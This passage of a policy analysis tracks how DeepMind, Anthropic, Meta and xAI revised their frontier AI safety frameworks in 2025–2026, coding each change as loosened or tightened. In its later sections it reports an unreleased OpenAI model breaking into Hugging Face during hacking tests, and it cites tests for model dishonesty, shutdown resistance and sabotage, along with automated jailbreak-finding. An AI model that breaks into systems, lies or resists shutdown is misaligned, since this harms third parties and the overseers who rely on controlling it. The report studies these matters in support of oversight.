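DeepMind had promised that after a launch, the safety case "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary". Deep Think's safety case was less than two months old at the time, so DeepMind may already have had the duty it was loosening. Keeping the promise would mostly have taken staff time.

A more far-reaching change lets DeepMind weigh its competitors' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate. DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The provision applies to misuse but is not in the deployment criteria for AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly when they lower their requirements because of a rival, but DeepMind makes no such promise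 here.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards, since each company can point to the others. DeepMind had already used similar reasoning for its security recommendations, though. In version 3.0 it also deleted a statement that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend" on other companies. It did not need the new provision for Gemini 3 Pro, because it judged that the model had reached no threshold.

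Version 2.0 named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve DeepMind's response to an alert. Version 3.0 names none, and leaves the approval of safety cases to the "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 did not name the body that approved safety cases either, so the change is smaller than it seems. But DeepMind also dropped the AGI Safety Council's duty to periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

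DeepMind also removed the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold. An inadequate safety case still blocks an external launch. The only remaining condition on further development is adequate security, and DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches what competitors apply to similar models.

### What version 3.1 strengthened

Version 3.1 is an exception to the usual pattern. By Zhu's count, DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. On Zhu's strict reading, DeepMind's account of the changes left out 48 percent of them, compared with 75 percent for version 3.0. That was the lowest share among the eight revisions with an account.

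The largest change in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a higher security standard, Security Level 2+, for the CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation thresholds. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with example measures such as dedicated insider risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded more insiders from the threats its own standard covers eleven months earlier. Models were close to the cybersecurity threshold, so Google DeepMind's tightening could soon have mattered.

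The burden of this standard is hard to score because DeepMind doesn't identify which of the measures are new to Google and recommends the standard only for models that reach a critical level. In the same revision, DeepMind added that it may find its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place".

DeepMind also introduced tracked capability levels, which it says will help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". One covers CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", and may again cover some of the models that the 2025 definition excluded. DeepMind was already applying CBRN safeguards as a precaution, so much of this level formalizes existing practice. The other is based on the first of the illustrative misalignment thresholds, and now requires DeepMind to assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if internal use is too dangerous. Gemini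 3 Pro had scored no better than Deep Think on the relevant tests, so that level was still far off.

A smaller edit could matter more once a model reaches a critical level. In version 3.0, DeepMind considered such a model acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions on safeguards and security. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", so the conditions are no longer just examples.

Some of the changes loosen testing requirements. DeepMind can now skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. After an alert, it may also update the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level; the earlier text suggested more assessments in that case. This could affect cybersecurity, where successive flagship models had triggered the alert. An alert that every model triggers is not much use, but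 changing the threshold could also remove a warning that outsiders rely on.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, calls the revision "a meaningful improvement" and praises the tracked levels and the security standard. But the reviewer finds the new governance section thin because it doesn't establish who can block a deployment. He or she also objects that DeepMind never explains the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, and that the framework has little external accountability.

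### Coding the changes

| Version | Change | Direction | Threshold at the revision | Was the old wording binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Hold after an alert becomes optional | Loosened | Distant | Probably not |
| 2.0 | Safety case for every misuse threshold | Tightened (cost 2) | Distant, but live within six months | – |
| 3.0 | CBRN threshold redefined | Mixed | Live | Probably not |
| 3.0 | Cybersecurity threshold loses its number | Mixed | Near | Undetermined |
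| 3.0 | AI research threshold loses "2x" and "can" | Loosened | Distant | No |
| 3.0 | Safety case updates become optional | Loosened | Live in CBRN | Possibly, but cheap to keep |
| 3.0 | Competitors' models count in deployment decisions | Loosened | Live in CBRN | Probably not |
| 3.0 | Councils no longer named | Loosened | Near in cybersecurity | Probably not |
| 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Added (cost 1 to 2) | Distant | – |
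| 3.0 | Safety case for large-scale internal use | Tightened (cost 0 to 1) | Distant | – |
| 3.1 | Security Level 2+ | Tightened (cost 0 to 2) | Near in cybersecurity | – |
| 3.1 | CBRN tracked level | Added (cost 0 to 1) | Undetermined | – |
| 3.1 | Misalignment threshold becomes a duty | Tightened (cost 1) | Distant | – |
| 3.1 | Low-risk releases can skip assessment | Loosened | Near in cybersecurity | Undetermined |
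| 3.1 | Alert thresholds may move | Loosened | Near in cybersecurity | Undetermined |

Several loosenings in version 3.0 concern thresholds that DeepMind's models had reached or were close to reaching, which fits the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind. But it is hard to find one that spared DeepMind a delay or a security upgrade. One reason is that its requirements for misuse were modest. DeepMind already met the recommended security level when Deep Think set off the CBRN alert, so it had little to gain from rewriting the rule.

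At least one of the six loosenings in version 3.1 did not affect a binding commitment. DeepMind replaced a promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it, but it did so seven months after the previous update, before the next one was due.

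## Anthropic's removal of the unilateral pause, 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 removes the parts of the pause that the 2024 revision had kept: the duty to withdraw a model or delete its weights if Anthropic could not protect it, and the ban on training more models of the same ability until the required security was in place. It also no longer describes the policy as a public commitment.

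### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's firmest promise is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it had used since May 2025. The recommendations include Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, a standard for stopping states from stealing model weights. In Version 2.2, Anthropic had required protection against states at the AI R&D-5 capability threshold and expected to require it at the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

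In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It gave up promises about future models. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, and dropped a promise to keep testing for dangerous cyber abilities, without explaining either change.

Anthropic also loosened its rules for testing. It had promised a full assessment whenever a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 has no such numerical trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and discusses a new public model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. The old trigger probably wasn't binding, because Anthropic was already testing its major models for their system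 cards.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. That case worried Anthropic, which argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

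### How close the higher thresholds were

AI R&D-4, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, was the nearest of the higher thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic could still rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it, but only with "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", so the threshold was already a practical constraint or very nearly one.

Keeping the AI R&D-4 rule would have required little extra work, though. Anthropic already had the required ASL-3 security, and on the same day it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered largely the same material as the required written case on misalignment.

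AI R&D-5 was further away but far more demanding, because it required protection against theft by states. Version 3.0 merged the two AI research thresholds into one at roughly the AI R&D-5 level, where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals introduced with version 3.0, describes reaching this level as plausible "as soon as early 2027".

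METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier and says that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

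July 15 is within six months of version 3.0 and November 10 is within twelve, so the old pause was possibly binding over the six-month window and probably binding over the twelve-month one. Neither conclusion is certain, because the old definition measured progress differently. Anthropic could also have used its exception for cases where a competitor is less careful and continued producing new models.

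### Whether an early rewrite counts

Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Models now pass most quick biology tests, but an extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are out by the time such trials finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone, since RAND considers its top level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

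No known launch was waiting on February 24, so a strict coder could use this account to conclude that Anthropic did not loosen a binding commitment. But that standard is too lenient for a company that drops a rule because it expects to be unable to keep it. Under a six-month window, a developer that always rewrote its rules nine months before they would bind would never be counted as loosening a binding commitment, however many it escaped.

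So the twelve-month window is the better one here, and on that window version 3.0 supports the loosening claim. The support would be stronger if Anthropic had already finished a model when it acted. Anthropic explained its reasons months before it declared the threshold met, which gave outsiders time to object. In May 2025, by contrast, it changed the insider rule eight days before a launch.

### Karnofsky's defense and the replies

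Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and considers the move away from an implied duty to pause its biggest change. Karnofsky defends the move partly with the argument about careless competitors. Karnofsky also points to how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and doubts that regulation strong enough to bind every developer is coming.

The old rules were burdensome, so they also created pressure to find that a model lacked a dangerous ability. That pressure distorts the assessments meant to reveal danger.

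If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, the old pause was already affecting the company before any model crossed a threshold, so the defense is partly an admission that the rule was starting to bind.

If the argument is right, Anthropic should also declare that it has crossed a threshold more readily once doing so burdens it less. The November announcement fits this prediction, but it is imperfect evidence. It appeared in a share prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks, and outsiders had already reached the same conclusion. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

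Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that finds the danger too high and justifies the release anyway will not get the same attention as a pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their rules without adding anything in return, and argue that a company facing a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

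Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, saying the company has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. His criticism is largely correct for models beyond the ASL-3 level. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

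### Which additions were new

Risk Reports are the most prominent addition, but much of their content was existing practice. Anthropic calls its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards a "proto-Risk Report". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made Risk Reports mandatory, and Anthropic published the first one with it.

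The new parts require Anthropic to publish the reports regularly, cover some models that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way, although they note that California and the European Union already expect developers to provide similar information. The reports take substantial work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone.

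The new duty is weaker in one respect than the promise Anthropic made with Opus 4.5. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic releases a stronger model between Risk Reports, it only has to discuss how the model changes the earlier analysis, and it can do so in the model's system card.

The external review requirement was a bigger step, at least as written. An outside organization must review a Risk Report and publish its opinion if the report covers a model beyond the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information important for judging the risk. No model met this condition in February, though Anthropic was already running trial reviews. METR published its review five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, so Anthropic accepted outside criticism before the policy clearly required it.

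The review also showed the limits of this openness. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

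The Roadmap had only a loose predecessor, the non-binding description of planned ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published in 2024. The Roadmap sets goals with target dates. Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them publicly but does not treat them as hard commitments. Some of the goals require expensive new projects, but the requirement to maintain a Roadmap is easy to meet.

Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost and without necessarily delaying a model. This promise nearly states as a rule the claim that developers tighten commitments where the burden is light. However, a light burden alone does not explain which commitments Anthropic adopted. Williams and Freund list other promises that would have demanded little and that it did not make, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals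 and board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the AI research threshold. Readers had asked whether it meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. Anthropic said it meant the pace, which is harder to double because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It also said it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic gave up nothing by saying so, since nothing had prevented it from pausing. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did later halt the general release of new advanced models.

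Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers. Version 3.2 also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. These changes took some control away from the company's executives while the AI research threshold was getting closer, so they are the best counterexample to the tightening claim among the 2026 revisions. However, the Trust cannot use these powers to block a release, and the reviews it requests may be private.

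In May, Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that significantly help capable teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one is broader in that it covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but narrower in that the model has to replace a scarce world-class specialist throughout the design and deployment of a weapon. Anthropic also fixed the baseline for comparison at the AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI had done with the tools of 2021.

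The change is therefore mixed. The Roadmap lists this ability among possible advances "in the next few months", so the threshold was near. But crossing it only requires Anthropic to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the most likely threats and share recommendations with policymakers.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again. A developer now meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly the reason. If AI progress normally means a ninefold gain in effective compute each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress happen in one.

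Under the new definition, the threshold is not met if AI research tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the overall rate has not doubled. A reader of the old text might have included this case, since the tools are making a dramatic difference. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is not a sign of that.

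This change took effect one week before the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gained little from the timing, although it looks bad. Crossing the threshold in July would mainly have made external review compulsory for a heavily redacted report, and METR reviewed the relevant section anyway. Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met in November and had not rewritten it again by December 2, when it updated its policy page.

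Version 3.4 also limits who sees the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic used to promise them to all staff with regular clearance; now it promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it is growing and some information is too sensitive to share so widely. The old rule was probably binding for the August report. Following it was cheap but could have exposed company secrets. Under the new rule, fewer employees can notice if the public version omits something important. Other changes let the reports cover only the period up to a date as much as 30 days before publication and let different outside reviewers handle different sections.

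### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

Because the Roadmap is outside the policy, Anthropic can change its goals without issuing a new version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the old wording of each goal, its date and the outcome:

| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; Anthropic then set no follow-up goal |
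| Start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Assess what an extremely secure research environment would require | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then mostly met |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8 |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Check Claude's training and behavior against its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met; retired on October 19 |
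| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |

The last goal was not trivial. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people it pays to find jailbreaks, using eight questions on each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.

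Anthropic delayed the secure research environment because it moved staff to a broad security upgrade due in July 2027, and it did little on the physical controls the project was supposed to include. This is poor evidence that Anthropic avoids expensive work, because it traded one security goal for another.

The goal concerning Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, was closer to missed than met. Anthropic had not tested its arguments for the model's alignment as extensively as it intended. It also stopped routinely screening training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the screening had found nothing that existing reviews didn't catch. It retired the goal three weeks before declaring that the AI research threshold had been met, although version 3.4 relies partly on this kind of alignment work at that threshold. Anthropic still assesses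 new models for alignment, so it gave up a deadline and part of the work.

### Coding the revisions

| Version | Change | Direction | Cost | Was the old wording binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Unilateral pause removed | Loosened | – | Possibly within six months; probably within twelve |
| 3.0 | Protection against states becomes a recommendation | Loosened | – | Possibly within six months; probably within twelve |
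| 3.0 | Fourfold compute trigger removed | Loosened | – | Probably not |
| 3.0 | Written case at AI R&D-4 removed | Loosened | – | Possibly, but cheap to keep |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports | Added | 1 to 2 | – |
| 3.0 | External review | Added | 0 at first; 2 once required | – |
| 3.0 | Duty to keep a Roadmap | Added | 1 | – |
| 3.0 | Matching competitors' safeguards | Added | 0 to 2 | – |
| 3.1 | AI research threshold clarified | Loosened, on the broader reading | – | Probably not |
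| 3.1 | Freedom to pause stated | Added | 0 | – |
| 3.2 | Trust's powers over external review | Tightened | 2 to 3 | – |
| 3.3 | Chemical and biological threshold rewritten | Mixed | – | Undetermined |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold narrowed | Loosened | – | Possibly, but cheap to keep |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees see complete Risk Reports | Loosened | – | Probably |
| 3.4 | Redactions disclosed | Added | 0 | – |
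| Roadmap | Secure research environment delayed | Loosened | – | Yes |
| Roadmap | Constitution goal retired | Loosened | – | Probably |

The change involving the Trust scores 3 if the coder treats the Trust's members as outsiders, because Anthropic then handed over a decision. It scores 2 if the coder treats them as part of the company's own governance, because the change then created a lasting obligation. Either way, Anthropic gave up more control through this change than through most of what it added in February, when it was replacing the pause.

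## Meta and xAI: release rules and numerical limits

On April 7, 2026, Meta relaxed its release rule for High-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It had a finished model waiting, whereas Anthropic, as far as outsiders know, had none when it dropped its pause six weeks earlier, in February. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on April 8, described the new framework as "more rigorous" and introduced it together with Muse Spark, the model behind the company's Meta AI assistant.

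### The release rule

In version 1.1, Meta rated a model High if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic outcome, and promised not to release such a model externally. Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, allows release once Meta has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

For chemical and biological risks, Meta also requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Its example uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. In that example, a model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the evidence is good enough.

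Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rated the model High for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to an attack. With safeguards, Meta rated it "moderate or lower". The deployed system scored 98 percent on BioTIER. In a general test of forbidden requests, attackers who adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. But that test covers all of Meta's content rules, so it is only indirect evidence about the biological safeguards.

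Meta soon used the new rule again to release the next version with safeguards. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, the company could not rule out a High rating for that model in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

### Unworkable or inconvenient?

Read literally, the old rule would have stopped Meta from releasing Muse Spark. But *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about the original text, took the rule to mean that Meta would reduce the risk before releasing a High model. The original table supports this reading. Next to "Do not release", it includes the instruction to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", which would serve little purpose if Meta could never release the model. On that interpretation, Meta mostly clarified a badly worded rule.

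A literal ban would also have been hard to sustain, because it depended on what a model could do without safeguards and would eventually have covered every leading model. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had been releasing models with comparable ratings by adding safeguards.

Still, the rule may have been inconvenient as well as badly drafted. Meta had fourteen months to correct the wording, and did so the day before it presented a model that the wording seemed to cover. Meta did announce the change, quoting the old and new instructions in its change log.

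The argument that the rule was unworkable is weaker for Critical models, for which Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations". In version 1.1, Meta already promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk. Under version 2, Meta may continue if it has reduced the risk to moderate or lower, although the standard in the summary table is only "acceptable levels".

In exchange, the Critical rating is easier to reach. A model used to qualify only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning it was the essential factor. Now a model qualifies if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios Meta has identified. Meta did not rate Muse Spark Critical, so the old promise to stop was not binding on it.

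### A change of scope under the same version number

It is also unclear whether the old framework covered Muse Spark. By March 28, 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 with an edited one that carried the same version number. Zhu found that Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer applied to models that match the abilities of the most advanced models, only to those that exceed them. A company catching up with its rivals could therefore release a dangerous model that its own framework did not cover.

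Muse Spark was close to this line. It beat both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of ten tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill, and trailed both on three. It was clearly behind in cybersecurity, solving 65.4 percent of the professional-level hacking problems in Cybench, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A strict reader of the edited text could argue that Muse Spark matched the frontier without exceeding it.

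Version 2 closes most of this gap. It covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a catastrophic risk area, and any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Meta tightened the rule when it had a model that the change affected, which counts against the hypothesis. The effect of the March 2025 edit is harder to judge, because it isn't clear that the edit spared Meta any testing that year.

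### What Meta added

Zhu does not break down the 57 commitments Meta added in version 2, but the framework and its change log show what kinds they are:

- **Risks:** Meta added loss of control as a third domain, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It also plans research on nuclear and radiological weapons and on AI that controls machines such as drones.
- **Reporting:** Meta will publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, and a specification of how its models should behave. Where it considers this appropriate, it will also send authorities a summary of the risks from internal use.
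- **Governance:** Meta named the officers responsible for the framework, promised them enough resources, and is developing a procedure for employees to report violations without retaliation.
- **Testing:** Meta will assess more capable models before trying them on a small share of users, and keep some safety tests hidden from the teams that train its models.

Much of the governance material required little new work, but the reports require continuing effort. The Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long. One testing rule could also delay a launch. If a model solves at least 75 percent of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates the model High and won't deploy it before completing harder tests. Three months after adopting this rule, Meta could no longer rule out a High rating in cybersecurity, so the rule was already close to affecting a launch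 when Meta adopted it.

The numerical limits for loss of control look much easier to meet. Meta's examples require a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, where a higher score means more honesty, and at most 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment, which tests for behavior such as resisting being shut down. Muse Spark scored 89.1 percent on MASK and 47.7 percent on Agentic Misalignment, so it met both limits without any change. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0 on Agentic Misalignment, which suggests a much stricter limit was feasible. The limits also apply only once a model has certain abilities, such as completing most software tasks that would take a professional two hours.

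### xAI's drafts and the August 2025 framework

xAI used MASK before Meta did. The test compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In the draft of February 20, 2025, xAI (2025) proposed that a model should lie less than "X%" of the time, with 50 percent as an example. The draft applied only to future models whose development had not yet begun.

It also contained example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill. For four of them, xAI listed the scores of existing models, all of which were over the limit:

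| Test | Example limit | Score of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 35.4% (best model, January 2025) |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (best model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

xAI's next models would probably have exceeded several of these limits if the limits applied to models without safeguards. But xAI may have meant them to apply to the scores of models trained to refuse dangerous questions, in which case the limits would have been easy to meet.

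xAI intended to publish a new version within three months but took six. In the meantime it launched Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) reported in July.

On August 20, xAI (2025) published the finished framework, which replaced the example limits for the six tests with a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To deploy a system, xAI also had to keep its dishonesty rate on MASK below 1 in 2. This tightened the limit on dishonesty, since the February figure had only been an example.

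Other promises became weaker. In the draft, xAI said it "will" have Grok tested by internal and qualified external red teams, people who try to defeat a model's safeguards. In August it promised to keep testing and improving Grok's resistance to attacks, but no longer said that outsiders would take part. It did cite independent tests of its models' hacking abilities, so it had not stopped using outsiders altogether. xAI had also said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent disaster. It now says it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted.

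In the December 30 version, xAI (2025) declared compliance with California's new law and kept both numerical limits. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its previous threshold was more than 100 deaths.

### The end of the numerical limits

On June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) removed both limits. It now decides whether each risk is "acceptable", using "a margin of security" that it doesn't quantify. The new text doesn't mention MASK and drops the list of results that xAI might publish, such as benchmark scores.

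The revision is stricter in some ways. xAI now promises to halt a model's development as well as its release if the risks are unacceptable. It must also identify the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and state-backed groups, whereas it previously aimed to stop only a "motivated non-state actor". In December, xAI relied on Grok's basic refusals to prevent cyber misuse because its models were less capable than professional hackers. By June, it considered leading models able to give attackers meaningful help, and it described filters and monitoring to prevent this.

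xAI explained none of this publicly, although California law by then required a justification, and Zhu found no account of its earlier revisions either. The Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its July index and gave it a failing grade, but the reviewers' evidence predates the loss of the limits.

### Was the MASK limit too lax to bind?

xAI's limit is loose because it allows a model to lie in almost half of all cases on the MASK benchmark. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted two weeks after the August version, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do" with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. xAI could also lower the rate easily, since its standing instructions tell its models not to deceive users.

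But a limit can be a poor safeguard and still restrict a developer. As Gallagher noted, xAI released its coding model even though the model exceeded the limit. The critique rejects xAI's defense of that release because the August text has no exception for coding. Following the plain wording would have required xAI to improve the model or withhold it. Other companies' models can also come close to the limit. In Meta's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 44.1 percent on MASK, and it would have failed xAI's limit if all its other answers were lies.

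The limit was therefore binding at least once, and xAI avoided it by how it interpreted the rule. It is less clear whether the limit was about to bind again in June 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April 7, describes continued testing on "a modified version" of MASK. The answer depends on the dishonesty rates of that model and its successors, and on whether the modified test is as hard as the original. A firm answer would require those rates for the models xAI released in the six months after the revision.

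### Coding the changes

| Version | Change | Direction | Cost | Was the old wording binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 1.1, edited | Models that only match the frontier leave the scope | Loosened | – | Undetermined |
| Meta 2 | High models may be released with safeguards | Loosened | – | Yes if read literally; otherwise probably not |
| Meta 2 | "Stop" at Critical replaced | Mixed | – | No |
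| Meta 2 | Wider definition of a frontier model | Tightened | 1 to 2 | – |
| Meta 2 | Preparedness reports | Added | 2 | – |
| Meta 2 | No deployment before harder hacking tests | Added | 1 to 3 | – |
| Meta 2 | Example limits for loss of control | Added | 0 | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | Example limits on dangerous abilities dropped | Loosened | – | Undetermined |
| xAI, August 2025 | External red teams no longer promised | Loosened | – | Undetermined, but cheap to keep |
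| xAI, August 2025 | MASK limit becomes firm | Tightened | 0 as applied; 3 if applied to the coding model | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | Lower threshold for a catastrophe | Tightened | 0 | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | MASK limit removed | Loosened | – | Undetermined |
| xAI, June 2026 | Limit on restricted questions removed | Loosened | – | Undetermined |
| xAI, June 2026 | Security against more kinds of attacker | Tightened | 0 to 2 | – |

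The change to Meta's release rule has the most suspicious timing of these changes, and Meta loosened few other commitments in that revision. Meta loosened 11 of the 49 commitments in the old text, so if the release rule was the only binding one, a random choice of 11 would have included it 22 percent of the time. In June 2026, xAI loosened 24 of its 48 commitments, and a random choice of 24 would have included both numerical limits about 24 percent of the time. Even if all three rules were binding, neither revision alone would be strong statistical evidence that developers loosen commitments where they bind.

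## Costly restraint at live thresholds in the second half of 2026

In July 2026, weeks after xAI removed its numerical limits, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in another model, Astra. The loosening claim is about situations like this, because OpenAI's rule on Critical models was about to delay valuable work and the company could have rewritten it first. OpenAI kept the rule and slowed down. In November, Anthropic paused releases and delayed training, although its policy no longer clearly required either.

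### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then approved each kind of work separately before it resumed. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

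OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. It began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and promised to let government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

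OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold until August 28. It has not said how far behind schedule that was. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

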